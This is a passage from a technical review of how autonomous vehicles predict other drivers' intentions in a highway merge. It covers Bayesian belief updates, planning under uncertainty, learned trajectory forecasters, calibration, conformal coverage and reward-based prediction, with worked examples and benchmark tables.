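The basic filter treats each vehicle as if it were alone on the road, while the interaction-aware version processes vehicles in order of priority. In Zhang and colleagues' system, the car in front has priority within a lane. Between lanes, priority goes to the car that will be further along the road after a set time. If a mode would take a lower-priority car into the predicted path of a higher-priority one, the software changes the estimate to avoid a collision. It adds the size of this correction to the mode's prediction error, so modes that require a large correction become less probable.

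*Interaction-Aware Motion Planning for Autonomous Vehicles with Multi-Modal Obstacle Uncertainty Predictions* (Zhou, Olofsson and Frisk, 2022) uses a similar priority order with seven manoeuvre models, whose parameters come from recorded highway traffic. Under this order, a fast car can have priority over a slower one ahead of it in the next lane. In the merge, if B is faster than the ego vehicle and will end up further along, B has priority, so the filter does not expect it to make room. The interaction model then leaves out the driver's willingness to yield, which the ego vehicle most needs to know.

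### Planning on the whole belief

A planner can account for the remaining uncertainty by weighting the penalty for each outcome by its probability. Suppose merging behind B has a penalty of 10, while merging ahead has a penalty of 0 if B yields and 100 if B holds its speed. After the first observation, the expected penalty for merging ahead is 0.413 × 100 = 41, so the ego vehicle should merge behind B even though B is more likely to yield than not. After the second observation, the expected penalty falls to 1.9, and merging ahead is the better choice. A planner that considered only the most likely intention would have merged ahead after the first observation.

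*Fast and Scalable Game-Theoretic Trajectory Planning with Intentional Uncertainties* (2025) compares the two approaches in 500 simulations each of an intersection and a merge. Updating the belief with Bayes' rule improved both. Using the whole distribution worked better, which the paper attributes to the plan being optimal on average over the possible intentions.

The formal model for this kind of planning is the partially observable Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, observations, the probabilities that connect them, and a reward for the ego vehicle. The state includes the other drivers' intentions, which the ego vehicle cannot see, so it chooses actions according to its belief about them. An exact solution has to consider every observation that might follow each action and the new belief each observation would produce. In traffic, the number of cases grows too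 quickly for an exact solution.

Jin, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Vec-QMDP*, use an approximation that assumes all uncertainty will disappear after the ego vehicle's first action. They draw 64 possible futures from a neural trajectory predictor and estimate the value of each action as

Q(belief, action) ≈ average over futures of [immediate reward + γ × best later value in that future]

where γ reduces the value of later rewards. On 272 difficult scenes from the nuPlan benchmark, with simulated traffic that reacted to the ego vehicle, their planner scored 84.2 and took 9 ms to plan. A planner that did not make this assumption scored 82.8 and took 259 ms. Neither time includes the neural predictor.

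The approximation underestimates the penalty for waiting. In the merge, at a belief of 0.587, it estimates a penalty of only 0.413 × 10 = 4.1 for waiting one step, because it assumes the ego vehicle will then know whether to merge ahead or behind. It also gives the ego vehicle no reason to probe, since it assumes this information will arrive anyway. The other cars follow fixed trajectories within each sampled future, so the planner does not predict that B will brake in response to the ego vehicle moving over.

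#### Acting to learn the intention

Zhu and colleagues' planner does account for what its actions could reveal. It builds a tree of the other driver's possible reactions and updates the belief along each branch. An action that would distinguish a cautious driver from an aggressive one can therefore be worthwhile even if it is worse in the short term. In their ramp-merging simulation, the ego vehicle briefly accelerated after 0.8 seconds. The other car yielded, the belief shifted to "cautious", and the ego vehicle merged ahead without braking. In a similar test in *Situation-Aware Interactive MPC Switching for Autonomous Driving* (2025), the planner that probed the other driver's reaction merged in front, while the planners that didn't probe merged behind.

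Both examples are single episodes chosen to illustrate probing, and neither gives a success rate. Zhu and colleagues' simulated drivers follow the same model that the planner uses, so every driver is either cautious or aggressive, as the planner assumes. Mustafa and colleagues show a less favourable case with an uncooperative car. Their probing planner completed the merge, while two other planners were too confident that the car would yield and collided with it.

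### When the premises fail

Bayes' rule gives the correct probabilities only if the starting probabilities and likelihoods are correct, the list of intentions is complete, and the observations are independent of one another once the intention is known.

#### A missing intention

Suppose B's driver has not noticed the ego vehicle and is slowing gently behind a truck, braking at a steady 0.6 m/s². This driver is neither yielding nor holding speed, but the probabilities of those two intentions must still add up to 1. Because 0.6 is slightly closer to the 1.0 m/s² expected for "yield" than to the 0 expected for holding speed, every observation favours "yield". After 14 observations, or 1.4 seconds at ten per second, the probability of "yield" exceeds 0.99. Once B matches the truck's speed, it will stop braking, and the expected gap may never open.

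If B braked at 0.4 instead, the belief in holding speed would exceed 0.99 after ten observations. A small difference in braking therefore leads to near-certainty about opposite intentions, neither of which is correct. More data do not help, because the belief keeps moving towards whichever listed intention fits least badly.

One remedy is to add a catch-all intention, "other". Suppose it has a starting probability of 0.05, and that under it every value from accelerating at 3 m/s² to braking at 5 m/s² is equally likely. If B brakes at 3.0 m/s², that single observation raises the probability of "other" to 0.99. With only the original two intentions, the same emergency braking would have been very strong evidence of yielding.

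Even with the catch-all intention, however, the software does not detect the driver behind the truck. Each observation of 0.6 is well within the normal variation around 1.0, so "yield" still fits better than "other". The mismatch is clearer in the average. If the errors were independent, the average of 20 observations of a yielding driver would usually be within about 0.2 of 1.0, but here it is 0.4 below. The software could treat this difference as a warning, although a driver who is yielding gently might also cause it.

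#### An incorrect likelihood

*Behavior Identification and Prediction for a Probabilistic Risk Framework* (Gill, Pisu and colleagues, 2019) tested three filters, one each for driving straight, changing lanes to the left and changing lanes to the right. The lane-change models assumed that the vehicle would move sideways along a sine curve, but in a more realistic vehicle simulation its path differed slightly. When process noise (how far a vehicle may depart from its model) was set low, the software labelled the first few seconds of lane changes as straight driving.

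Increasing the process noise made the models more tolerant and shortened the detection time from about 3 seconds to 1.3. But in an earlier set of simulations, where the process noise also affected the simulated motion, the software never identified straight driving at the highest noise setting and kept switching between left and right lane changes. Allowing more noise in the velocities than in the positions worked better, and the software then detected lane changes in 0.95 seconds and straight driving in 1.5.

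#### Repeated evidence

Suppose the tracking software smooths its measurements and reports the same braking value of 0.8 ten times in one second. The first report raises the belief that the driver intends to yield from 0.3 to 0.587. Treating all ten reports as independent observations would raise it to 0.99999, even though the last nine add no new information.

Drivers' habits can also make the errors correlated, even if the sensor is perfect. Someone who yields gently, for example, will brake less than average at every time step. If the correlation between any two errors is 0.5, ten observations contain only as much information as 1.8 independent ones. Ten observations averaging 0.8 should then give a belief of 0.79. Zhu and colleagues' planner assumes independent errors, although it takes observations 0.1 seconds apart in the ramp merge.

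Designers can reduce the effect by using fewer observations or giving each one less influence. They can also estimate the driver's usual braking rate as a second hidden quantity, which accounts for the shared error directly but requires more data about a driver the ego vehicle has only just begun to observe.

### Learning intentions without a fixed list

Some systems learn their own representation of intent, so designers do not have to list the possibilities. Wu, Chandra and colleagues (2023) tested an early example for driving, *iPLAN*, in simulated highway traffic. Several vehicles learn to drive by trial and error, a method called multi-agent reinforcement learning. Each learns independently, without sharing its neural network or exchanging messages.

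Each vehicle estimates two things about every neighbour. One is a lasting driving style, and the other is the neighbour's immediate response to nearby traffic. Both are lists of numbers with no predefined meaning, and they become useful because the software trains them to predict what the neighbour will do next. The style estimate changes gradually:

new estimate = η × network's proposal + (1 − η) × old estimate

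This resembles a belief update, but the result contains no probabilities, so a planner cannot read from it the chance that B will yield.

The researchers tested iPLAN in mild traffic, where 80% of the other vehicles drove normally, and in chaotic traffic, where 60% were aggressive or conservative. The table gives the percentage of learning vehicles that finished an episode without a collision, averaged over 64 episodes.

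| Method | Mild | Chaotic |
|---|---|---|
| iPLAN with both estimates | 68.4 | 67.8 |
| Immediate response only | 68.4 | 61.9 |
| Driving style only | 45.6 | 35.3 |
| Independent learning without intent estimates | 49.1 | 42.5 |
| QMIX, a centrally trained method | 67.5 | 19.7 |

Most of the benefit came from estimating immediate responses. Estimating driving style alone did not increase collision-free driving, and its additional benefit in chaotic traffic was within the margin of error. Nearly a third of the vehicles crashed even with both estimates. Wu and colleagues warn that the system may fail with driving strategies it did not encounter in training. The problem of missing intentions therefore remains, and a gap in the training data is harder to see than an omission from a written list.

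*Generalized Intention Modeling in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Odrowaz-Sypniewski, Bayrooti and colleagues, 2026), a successor in general multi-agent learning, questions whether any single definition of intent suits every task. It points out that an opponent's next move matters most in rock-paper-scissors, while chess requires predicting positions further ahead. The paper's system, MIX, learns four representations, which predict the opponent's actions, the opponent's observations, future states and the learner's own future rewards. It then learns how much to use each one. MIX matched or outperformed earlier methods on tasks including poker and simulated football, but the researchers did not test it on driving.

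Recent driving systems also vary in how independently the vehicles learn. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *TSC*, train vehicles together with a shared network to infer which of them should go first. Each vehicle then drives using only its own observations. *IntNet* (2026) avoids much of the inference by having vehicles send one another their intentions. This would resolve the merge if B were similarly equipped, but a human driver sends no such message, and the system does not yet handle delayed or lost messages.

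## Learned probabilities over whole trajectories

Engineers train a neural forecaster on recorded traffic to output trajectories and their probabilities directly, so it doesn't need the list of intentions or the driver models that Bayes' rule requires. How much a planner can rely on those probabilities depends largely on the training method.

### From tracks and a map to a mixture

Most current forecasters consist of an encoder, which turns the scene into lists of numbers, and a decoder, which turns those numbers into trajectories. Prutsch, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues (2026), in *SHARP*, describe a typical design:

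1. The software expresses each vehicle's track relative to that vehicle's latest position and heading, so that braking looks the same wherever it happens. It treats each piece of lane in a similar way.
2. Small networks turn every track and every piece of lane into a token, a list of numbers that summarises it. The software then adds the token's place in the scene and its type.
3. The tokens exchange information through a calculation called attention.
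4. A fixed number of learned vectors, called mode queries, collect information from the tokens. Each query stands for one possible future.
5. Two small networks turn each query into a trajectory and a probability.

*SHARP* carries its tokens over from one short observation window to the next, which helps it predict the motion of cars that have just come into view. *Recall to Predict* (Vivekanandan, Abouelazm and Zöllner, 2026) starts each query from a stored trajectory, so an engineer can see which motion a forecast came from.

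In the attention step, the network computes a query vector q for the token it is updating, and a key vector k and a value vector for every token in the scene. The weight on token j is

weightⱼ = exp(q·kⱼ / √D) / Σ exp(q·kᵢ / √D)

where D is the length of the vectors and the sum runs over all the tokens. The updated token is built from the values, averaged with these weights. Suppose that, for car B, the scaled scores q·k/√D are 2 for the ego vehicle, 1 for B's lane and 0 for a truck behind. The weights are then 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

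Attention weights add up to 1, but they are internal to the network and are not estimates of what drivers intend. A weight of 0.67 on the ego vehicle does not mean that B's driver will yield with probability 0.67, or even that the driver has seen the ego vehicle. A network computes many sets of these weights across its layers. Training compares only the final output with what happened, so it never checks the weights against a driver's intentions.

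That output is usually a mixture of bell curves, like the one in the negative log-likelihood formula, but with a curve for every time step:

p(trajectory) = Σₖ pₖ × Πₜ N(xₜ; μₖₜ, Cₖₜ)

At time step t, mode k predicts position μₖₜ with spread Cₖₜ, and xₜ is the true position. The formula treats the time steps within a mode as independent, so it overcounts repeated evidence, as the Bayesian update does.

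### Likelihood training and winner-take-all training

A recording contains only one future per scene. If B held its speed, the recording doesn't show how B would have braked had its driver yielded, so training has to fit several modes to a single outcome.

Likelihood training raises the density that the whole mixture gives to the recorded trajectory. Each mode takes part in the correction according to its responsibility,

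rₖ = pₖ × densityₖ / Σ pⱼ × densityⱼ

which is Bayes' rule applied after the event: the probability that mode k produced the recording. In theory this favours accurate probabilities. In practice, modes that start out close together share every correction and move the same way, and they often end up as near-copies of one another. Researchers call this mode collapse.

Winner-take-all training corrects only the predicted trajectory closest to the recorded one and raises its probability. The other trajectories are left unchanged, so they can cover other futures. Wu and colleagues, in their 2026 paper on training and inference, show that this is close to k-means clustering, which assigns each data point to its nearest centre and then moves each centre to the mean of its points. Each predicted trajectory likewise settles at the mean of the recordings closest to it. Its probability settles at the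 share of recordings closest to it, which depends on how finely the other trajectories divide the data.

Suppose B's driver holds speed in 70 of 100 recorded merges and yields in 30, and the forecaster has six modes. The drivers who hold speed travel at different speeds, so five modes cover them, with 14 recordings each. The sixth mode covers all 30 drivers who yield. "Yield" is then the most probable single mode, at 0.30 against 0.14 for each of the others, although the total probability of holding speed is 0.70. A planner that used only the most probable mode would plan for the less likely manoeuvre.

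Wu and colleagues found the same pattern in a small artificial example with three true clusters. Likelihood training by gradient descent collapsed. Winner-take-all training covered all three clusters but split them so unevenly that the three most probable modes missed the largest cluster.

They then tested three published forecasters that each output 64 trajectories and compared ways of reducing these to the five that a planner might use. The table gives the final error, in metres, of the closest of the five on the nuScenes and Waymo datasets.

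| How the five were obtained | Wayformer, nuScenes | MTR-e2e, nuScenes | EMP, nuScenes | Wayformer, Waymo | MTR-e2e, Waymo | EMP, Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five most probable | 8.29 | 5.37 | 4.86 | 10.99 | 6.34 | 9.26 |
| Most probable, skipping near-duplicates | 7.02 | 4.44 | 4.40 | 10.78 | 5.86 | 6.66 |
| Merging neighbours into five clusters | 3.05 | 2.85 | 2.53 | 4.97 | 3.55 | 3.86 |
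| Training for five from the start | 2.98 | 2.94 | 2.45 | 3.71 | 3.39 | 3.46 |

Choosing by probability did badly in every case. Merging did much better, although part of its advantage may come from creating new trajectories by averaging those in a cluster. On Waymo, however, complete misses were more common with merging than with skipping near-duplicates for all three forecasters.

In a cleaner test of the probabilities, Wu and colleagues left all 64 trajectories unchanged and retrained only the part of the network that outputs the probabilities, using responsibilities in place of the all-or-nothing credit. On nuScenes, the final error of the five most probable Wayformer trajectories fell from 8.29 m to 5.70 m, and the negative log-likelihood of the five-mode mixture fell by 59%. On Waymo, the final error fell by only 5.7%, and the miss rate rose from 0.695 to 0.757. The retrained probabilities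 therefore rank the modes better, at least on nuScenes, but the experiments do not measure calibration. If designers know how many modes they need, Wu and colleagues recommend training for that number directly.

Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Mode-as-Sequence*, change the training rule instead. Their forecaster, ModeSeq, produces its modes in order, each conditioned on the earlier ones. Training rewards the earliest mode that comes close enough to the recording and treats later matches as mistakes, which pushes later modes towards other futures. On Waymo validation data, replacing winner-take-all training with this rule cut the miss rate from 15.0% to 14.6%, but raised the final error of the closest mode from 1.15 m to 1.19 m.

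### Two sensible forecasts that collide

A forecast can be accurate for each vehicle separately but wrong about what the two do together. Suppose that in 100 recorded merges like the one with B, the merging car went ahead in 30 and the highway car yielded in 30. Two marginal forecasts of 0.3, one for each car, are then perfectly calibrated. The table compares the product of the two forecasts with the recorded outcomes.

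| Outcome | Share of recorded merges | Product of the marginal forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Merging car goes ahead, B yields | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| Merging car goes ahead, B holds speed | 0.02 | 0.21 |
| Merging car waits, B yields | 0.02 | 0.21 |
| Merging car waits, B holds speed | 0.68 | 0.49 |

The product makes the dangerous combination about ten times as likely as it was in the recordings. It also gives a probability of 0.21 to both drivers waiting for each other, which hardly ever happened.

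Wang (2026), in *From Learned-Mode AV-Traffic Pairing to Planner Decisions*, ran a similar test on a trained joint forecaster, using 1,400 Argoverse 2 scenes. Wang re-paired each learned future of the ego vehicle with each learned future of the surrounding traffic but kept the forecast for each individual vehicle the same. Error measures for individual vehicles therefore could not change, but a simple planner chose a different plan in 3.0% of cases. Neither the original nor the re-paired forecasts led to plans that fitted the recorded traffic clearly better.

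### Joint forecasts and M2I

Each mode of a joint forecast contains one trajectory per vehicle and a single probability for the combination. *SHARP* first makes marginal forecasts, then lets the mode queries of different vehicles exchange information. The joint version of ModeSeq predicts scenes from the start.

Training a model to predict whole scenes is harder than training it to predict single trajectories. According to *IMR* (2026), correcting each vehicle's closest predicted trajectory separately gives varied forecasts in which vehicles travel the wrong distance, while correcting only the closest predicted scene leads to mode collapse, where the forecasts become too similar. *IMR* combines the two corrections.

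Joint forecasts do not rule out collisions either. In Waymo's two-vehicle test, ModeSeq's most confident joint forecast overlapped with some road user in 13% of vehicle cases. This figure includes overlaps with road users whose motion was not part of the joint forecast.

Conditional prediction builds the joint forecast in two stages. M2I, a forecaster from 2022, labelled one vehicle in each pair the influencer and the other the reactor. It predicted the influencer's trajectories on their own, then the reactor's trajectories given each of those. It multiplied the probabilities and kept the highest-scoring pairs of trajectories. If B is the influencer in the merge, it yields with probability 0.30. The merging car goes ahead in 0.28/0.30 = 93% of the cases where B yields, so the pair gets 0.30 × 0.93 = 0.28, which matches the recordings.

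M2I's labels assume that influence runs one way, but in a merge each driver reacts to the other. We also cannot tell from the arithmetic which label is right, because the calculation is again 0.30 × 0.93 = 0.28 when the merging car is the influencer.

### Observing an action and choosing it

With the labels assigned that way, B yields in 93% of the cases in the table where the merging car goes ahead. A planner would be wrong to treat 0.93 as the probability that B will yield if the ego vehicle goes ahead.

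The human drivers in the recordings mostly went ahead after B's driver had made room, flashed the headlights or waved them in, so their going ahead is evidence that B's driver was already willing to yield. If the ego vehicle went ahead regardless of such signals, it would also meet the 70 drivers in 100 who meant to hold their speed. B would yield in 30% of merges if none of those drivers reacted, and in 65% if half of them braked to avoid a crash. The recordings contain only two cases in which a car pulled out in front of a driver who was holding speed, which is too few to estimate how often such drivers brake.

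In statistical terms, the 0.93 is the result of conditioning on an action, but the planner needs the result of intervening, often written P(B yields | do(go ahead)). The two agree if the forecaster's inputs include everything that affected both the merging driver's choice and B's response, and if the recordings contain enough examples of each choice in similar situations. Recorded tracks may show B braking early, but they omit signals such as a wave of the hand.

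Some planners condition their predictions on their own plans. Wang's planner multiplies the probability of each joint mode by exp(−d/τ), where d is the average distance between the plan and the mode's path for the ego vehicle, and τ is a setting in metres. For example, two joint modes might be "ahead and yield", with probability 0.3, and "wait and hold", with probability 0.7. If the plan to go ahead is 1 m from the first path and 9 m from the second, the probability that B yields rises from 0.3 to 0.76 with τ = 4, and to 0.999 with τ = 1. Wang tested both settings. B's driver has done nothing in the meantime, so the probability rises only because the planner treats its plan as if it were an observation.

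### Where the benchmarks stand

Changes to both main public benchmarks have made it harder to tell which system currently leads. Waymo has announced no formal competition for 2026 on its *Challenges* page, although its leaderboards still accept entries. Argoverse has released the test answers for Argoverse 2 because it is moving away from hosted servers, so new scores can be trusted only if researchers don't tune their systems on the test data.

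Waymo ranks systems by soft mAP, which runs from 0 to 1. A forecast counts as a hit if it ends close enough to the true position, and in the two-vehicle task this must hold for both vehicles. The score is high if hits have higher confidence than misses. According to the rules in Waymo's *Interaction Prediction*, only the order of the confidences matters, and they need not add up to 1. Squaring every confidence would turn 0.3 into 0.09 but leave the score unchanged. Zhou and colleagues describe ModeSeq's confidences as calibrated, but a good soft mAP is evidence only that they are ranked well.

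The table gives the best and next-best scores in the comparisons that Zhou and colleagues published in May 2026.

| Benchmark and measure | Best | Next |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo, single vehicles, soft mAP (higher is better) | MTR v3, 0.497 | ModeSeq, 0.474 |
| Waymo, interacting vehicles, soft mAP (higher is better) | Parallel ModeSeq, 0.298 | IMPACT, 0.272 |
| Argoverse 2, single vehicles, Brier-minFDE (lower is better) | ModeSeq, 1.87 | MTR++, 1.88 |

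MTR v3 also used lidar data. Its score comes from several models combined, as do the scores of MTR++ and of ModeSeq on single Waymo vehicles. Parallel ModeSeq won Waymo's 2025 interaction challenge, but in 38% of cases none of its six joint forecasts was close enough for all the vehicles involved. On the Argoverse 2 multi-vehicle benchmark, *IMR* reports an improvement of 0.06 in average Brier-minFDE over QCNeXt, the previous leader.

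The top systems for predicting single vehicles in Argoverse 2 are only a few hundredths apart, much less than the differences between kinds of forecast. The figures below are average final errors after six seconds on the Argoverse 2 test set. *Learned versus Kinematic Trajectory Prediction under Reduced Observation Frequency* (Gadzhiev and Morochko, 2026) reports the first two, and *Streaming Real-Time Trajectory Prediction Using Endpoint-Aware Modeling* (2026) reports the others.

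| Forecast | Final error |
|---|---|
| Constant velocity | 11.62 m |
| Small neural network that sees only the vehicle's own track | 8.25 m |
| QCNet, which also sees the map and other vehicles: most probable trajectory | 4.30 m |
| QCNet: closest of six trajectories | 1.29 m |

QCNet's six predicted trajectories usually include a good one, but the one it ranks first is on average more than three times as far from the vehicle's actual path as the closest of the six. Part of this gap is unavoidable because drivers' intentions are uncertain, but it makes a planner depend heavily on the probabilities attached to the six trajectories.

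### Measured calibration

Calibration has received much less attention than distance error, as Wang and colleagues note in their 2025 survey. Researchers usually measure calibration by expected calibration error. They group forecasts by predicted probability, calculate the gap between the average predicted probability and the observed frequency in each group, and average the gaps, weighted by group size.

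*Robust lane-change intention anticipation under uncertainty* (2026) reports errors below 10% for raw lane-change probabilities, and below 6% for the better of its two models. Correcting the probabilities on separate data reduced the error further. Temperature scaling, a simple correction of this kind, divides the scores behind the probabilities by a constant, which keeps the modes in the same order. With a constant of 2, a forecast of 0.9 for "yield" and 0.1 for "hold" becomes 0.75 and 0.25.

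The most detailed recent figures come from *CoSel* (2026), a driving system that can combine the ego vehicle's detections with those of roadside sensors. On 5,962 frames from simulated towns, the calibration error of its mode probabilities was 0.008 to 0.013. An average this low is easier to reach when most modes correctly have probabilities near zero.

The same forecasts were much less reliable about collisions. For test trajectories driven at constant speed, the calibration error of the predicted collision risk was 0.073 to 0.079. With detections from the ego vehicle and the roadside, a predicted risk of 0.35 corresponded to an actual collision frequency of 0.24, and 0.75 corresponded to 0.57, so both predictions overestimated the risk. But even good mode probabilities cannot account for a vehicle that the sensors never detected. With only the ego vehicle's own detections, 7.1% of the trajectories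 with a predicted risk of zero hit another road user, compared with 2.4% with all sources of information.

### Coverage guarantees and their conditions

Conformal prediction estimates how large a region must be to contain a vehicle's true position a given share of the time. It works with any forecaster, even if its probabilities are wrong. Suppose engineers set aside 99 recorded merges, measure the forecast error in each and sort the errors from smallest to largest. If the 90th is 3.2 m, they draw a circle of radius 3.2 m around the next forecast position. Provided the new merge is like the others, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so the circle contains the true position with a probability of at least 90%.

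Here, a scene is "like the others" if all the scenes are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling their order would not change their joint probability. The trajectories must be exchangeable with one another, but points within a trajectory can depend on each other, as *Conformalized Kalman Filters for State Estimation with Trustworthy Confidence Regions* (2026) points out.

In tests that meet this condition, the method's coverage is close to its target. In *Multi-Variable Conformal Prediction* (2026), regions for vehicle positions with a 95% target averaged 95.0% coverage over 500 calibration runs. The highway forecasts in *Uncertainty-Aware Optimization for Physics-Aware Highway Trajectory Prediction* also came close to 95% coverage after a conformal correction.

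The guarantee is narrower than it may appear, for several reasons:

- It is an average over possible calibration sets, while a manufacturer may calibrate only once. With 99 scenes and a 90% target, the coverage actually obtained typically varies by about three percentage points either way.
- It is also an average over scenes. If 80% of scenes are easy and have 97.5% coverage, and the other 20% are merges with 60% coverage, the total is exactly 90%.
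- Coverage at each time step is weaker than coverage of the whole path. With ten steps at 95% each, the whole path might stay inside its regions only half the time. *Conformalized Kalman Filters* generally prefers to calibrate on the largest error along each trajectory, which covers the full path directly.

Bousias, Lindemann and Pappas (2026) also warn in *eCP* that over long horizons the prediction regions can grow until they are no longer informative. After four seconds, a single region that covers both the "yield" and "hold" positions of car B also covers the 8 m between them, where B is unlikely to be. *Hybrid Probabilistic Zonotopes for Identifiable and Refinable Predictive Uncertainty* (2026) instead gives each mode its own region. Coverage stayed at about 90%, and on Argoverse 2 the combined regions were far smaller than a single box. In a test on vehicles at unfamiliar speeds, coverage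 rose to 99.8%, so the regions were larger than necessary. A different shift in traffic could just as well make them too small.

The ego vehicle's own driving can break exchangeability. Engineers calibrate the regions on merges in which human drivers chose when to pull out. If the ego vehicle uses the regions to pull out when those drivers would have waited, B's driver faces a situation that is rare in the calibration data, and the 90% guarantee no longer applies.

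## Predicting actions from a driver's reward

Reward-based methods predict that car B's driver will usually do what serves the driver best. If a method correctly describes what the driver wants, it can also predict responses that are rare in recorded traffic, such as how the driver reacts when the ego vehicle pulls out without waiting for a signal.

### A reward for car B's driver

Engineers usually write a reward as a weighted sum of features, which are measurable properties of an outcome:

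R = θ₁ × feature₁ + θ₂ × feature₂ + …

Each feature weight θ describes how much the driver values or dislikes that feature. The weights on candidate predictions instead describe how accurate those predictions have been.

Suppose B's driver dislikes losing time (−0.6), braking (−0.4) and having another car very close (−3). Yielding means losing time and braking, so its reward is −1. Holding speed has a reward of 0 if the ego vehicle waits, but −3 if it merges, because the two cars would then be very close.

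A driver who always chose the higher reward would yield to every merging car and to no waiting car. Boltzmann rationality allows for less consistent choices:

P(action) = exp(β × R(action)) / Σ exp(β × R(each action))

The precision β sets how reliably the driver picks the better action. Both actions are equally likely when β is zero, and the driver almost always picks the better one when β is large.

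| Driver and precision | Ego vehicle | Reward for yielding | Reward for holding | Probability of yielding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 1 | Merges | −1 | −3 | 0.88 |
| Ordinary, 1 | Waits | −1 | 0 | 0.27 |
| Ordinary, 0.2 | Merges | −1 | −3 | 0.60 |
| Bold, 1 | Merges | −1 | −0.5 | 0.38 |

The bold driver differs only in the feature weight on closeness, which is −0.5 instead of −3.

Small changes in precision can change the ego vehicle's decision. The earlier penalties were 10 for merging behind B and 100 for merging ahead if B holds its speed. If B yields with probability 0.88, merging ahead has an expected penalty of 12, so merging behind is slightly better. At precision 1.2, the expected penalty of merging ahead falls to 8, which makes it the better choice.

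When a decision affects later ones, R also includes the discounted value of what follows. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that economists and machine-learning researchers reached the same formula from different assumptions. Economists assume that people always choose their best option, but that observers can't see part of their reward. For example, B's driver might be late for work. Machine-learning researchers add a bonus for varied behaviour to the reward, although Rawat and Rust question why a person would want one.

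In the economists' version, the hidden parts must be independent across options and follow a Gumbel distribution. Near-duplicate options violate the independence requirement. If engineers list gentle and firm yielding as separate options, each with a reward of −1, the probability that B yields to a waiting car rises from 0.27 to 0.42, although the driver has not changed.

### Learning the reward from recorded driving

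Inverse reinforcement learning estimates a driver's reward from observed driving. The maximum-entropy version assumes that the probability of a whole trajectory is proportional to the exponential of its total reward. It finds the feature weights as follows:

1. Engineers choose the features, and the software averages them over the recorded trajectories.
2. Starting from a guess at the feature weights, the software calculates the probability of each possible trajectory.
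3. It uses these probabilities to calculate the average features that the model predicts.
4. It changes each feature weight by a step size times the recorded average minus the predicted average.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 until the two averages match.

Each round makes the recorded trajectories more probable under the model, provided the steps are small enough. Of all distributions whose feature averages match those in the recorded data, the final distribution has the highest entropy, meaning it is the most spread out. The method is named after this property.

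Suppose B's driver yielded in 88 of 100 recorded merges and held speed in 12, and only the feature weight on closeness is unknown. The recorded average of closeness is 0.12. If the starting guess for this weight is −1, yielding and holding speed have equal rewards, so the predicted average is 0.50. A step size of 4 then moves the feature weight to −1 + 4 × (0.12 − 0.50) = −2.52, and the predicted average falls to 0.18. Further rounds bring the feature weight to about −3.

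Like a learned forecaster, a reward model can give misleading predictions when a car uses it to choose an action but it was fitted to cases where that action was only observed. Fitting the reward to the 30 earlier cases where the merging car went ahead would give holding speed a reward of −3.6 and reproduce the misleading 0.93, unless the features include the signals that the merging drivers saw.

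#### Hierarchical inverse reinforcement learning

The second step is difficult because a car has infinitely many possible trajectories. In *Probabilistic Prediction of Interactive Driving Behavior via Hierarchical Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Sun, Zhan and Tomizuka (2018) approximated the reward around each recorded trajectory with a quadratic function, so the sum over trajectories has a known formula.

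The prediction also has two levels. The upper level gives the probability of each manoeuvre, such as yielding or passing, and the lower level gives a distribution of trajectories for each manoeuvre. Each manoeuvre has its own feature weights, since a driver who has decided to yield may care less about speed. The features include speed, acceleration, jerk (how abruptly acceleration changes), distance to other cars and the driver's immediate goal. Drivers merging in front also have a courtesy feature, which measures how much they reduce the other driver's reward.

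Sun and colleagues trained the system on 80 ramp merges from a California highway and tested it on 54 others. Their overall score adds up penalties for giving the true manoeuvre too little probability, raising false alarms about aggressive manoeuvres and missing dangerous ones, so lower is better. The system scored 0.205, compared with 0.236 for a neural network and 0.255 for a hidden Markov model. However, its penalty on the true manoeuvre was 0.112, about twice the neural network's 0.056. Its advantage therefore depends on how heavily the score weights the other two errors.

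#### Rewards from a neural network

Pei, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *GoIRL*, replaced the list of features with a neural network that assigns a reward to each cell of a 25 × 25 grid around the predicted car. The software calculates the value of each cell from the rewards still obtainable from it:

Q(cell, move) = reward of cell + V(next cell)

V(cell) = ln Σ exp(Q(cell, move))

The probability of a move is exp(Q − V). Training raises a cell's reward if cars in the recorded data visited it more often than the model predicted. The software then samples 600 paths across the grid. A second network, trained with standard supervised learning, turns these paths into a few trajectories, each with a probability.

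On the original Argoverse benchmark, *GoIRL* had a Brier-minFDE of 1.80, against 1.84 for the next-best single model in the comparison. Its average penalty for poor probabilities was 0.623, and it would have been 0.694 with equal probabilities for all six modes, so its probabilities were only modestly informative. On nuScenes, the closest of five trajectories had an average error of 0.86 m, compared with 1.45 m for an earlier forecaster based on inverse reinforcement learning.

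Pei and colleagues argue that a learned reward should cope better with changed roads than a model that copies recorded trajectories. They marked part of a recorded intersection as undrivable, and *GoIRL* changed its forecast to avoid that area. A supervised model that also received information about drivable areas did not adjust its forecast. These are selected examples with no reported success rate, so they show only that such adaptation is possible.

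### How much a driver counts others' outcomes

B's driver may also care about what happens to the ego vehicle. Social value orientation, a measure from social psychology, represents this concern as an angle α:

R = cos α × own reward + sin α × others' reward

At 0°, only the driver's own reward counts, and at 45° the ego vehicle's reward counts just as much. Suppose the ego vehicle is waiting for a gap that would give it a reward of 2. Yielding gives B's driver a reward of −1, so a driver at 0° yields with probability 0.27. At 45°, the reward for yielding is 0.71 × (−1) + 0.71 × 2 = 0.71, and the probability rises to 0.67.

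*SocialTraj* (Zhou, Peng and Ma, 2025) estimates this angle for each surrounding vehicle and uses it to predict the vehicle's motion over the next five seconds. A network first summarises three seconds of the vehicle's past motion. Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning then updates a probability distribution over the angle, giving higher probability to angles that assign the observed motion a high reward. Finally, a diffusion model takes 200 steps to turn random noise into a predicted trajectory, using the vehicle's past motion, a sampled angle and the ego vehicle's plan.

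The table gives errors on the NGSIM highway recordings. The strongest baseline is a neural network called a sparse transformer.

| Version | Average error | Final error |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest baseline | 0.35 m | 0.88 m |
| Diffusion model without angle or ego plan | 0.41 m | 0.98 m |
| Angle fixed at 0° | 0.33 m | 0.80 m |
| Angle fixed at 45° | 0.31 m | 0.78 m |
| Angle fixed at 90° | 0.36 m | 0.89 m |
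| Estimated angle, no ego plan | 0.32 m | 0.81 m |
| Full SocialTraj, 200 steps | 0.28 m | 0.71 m |
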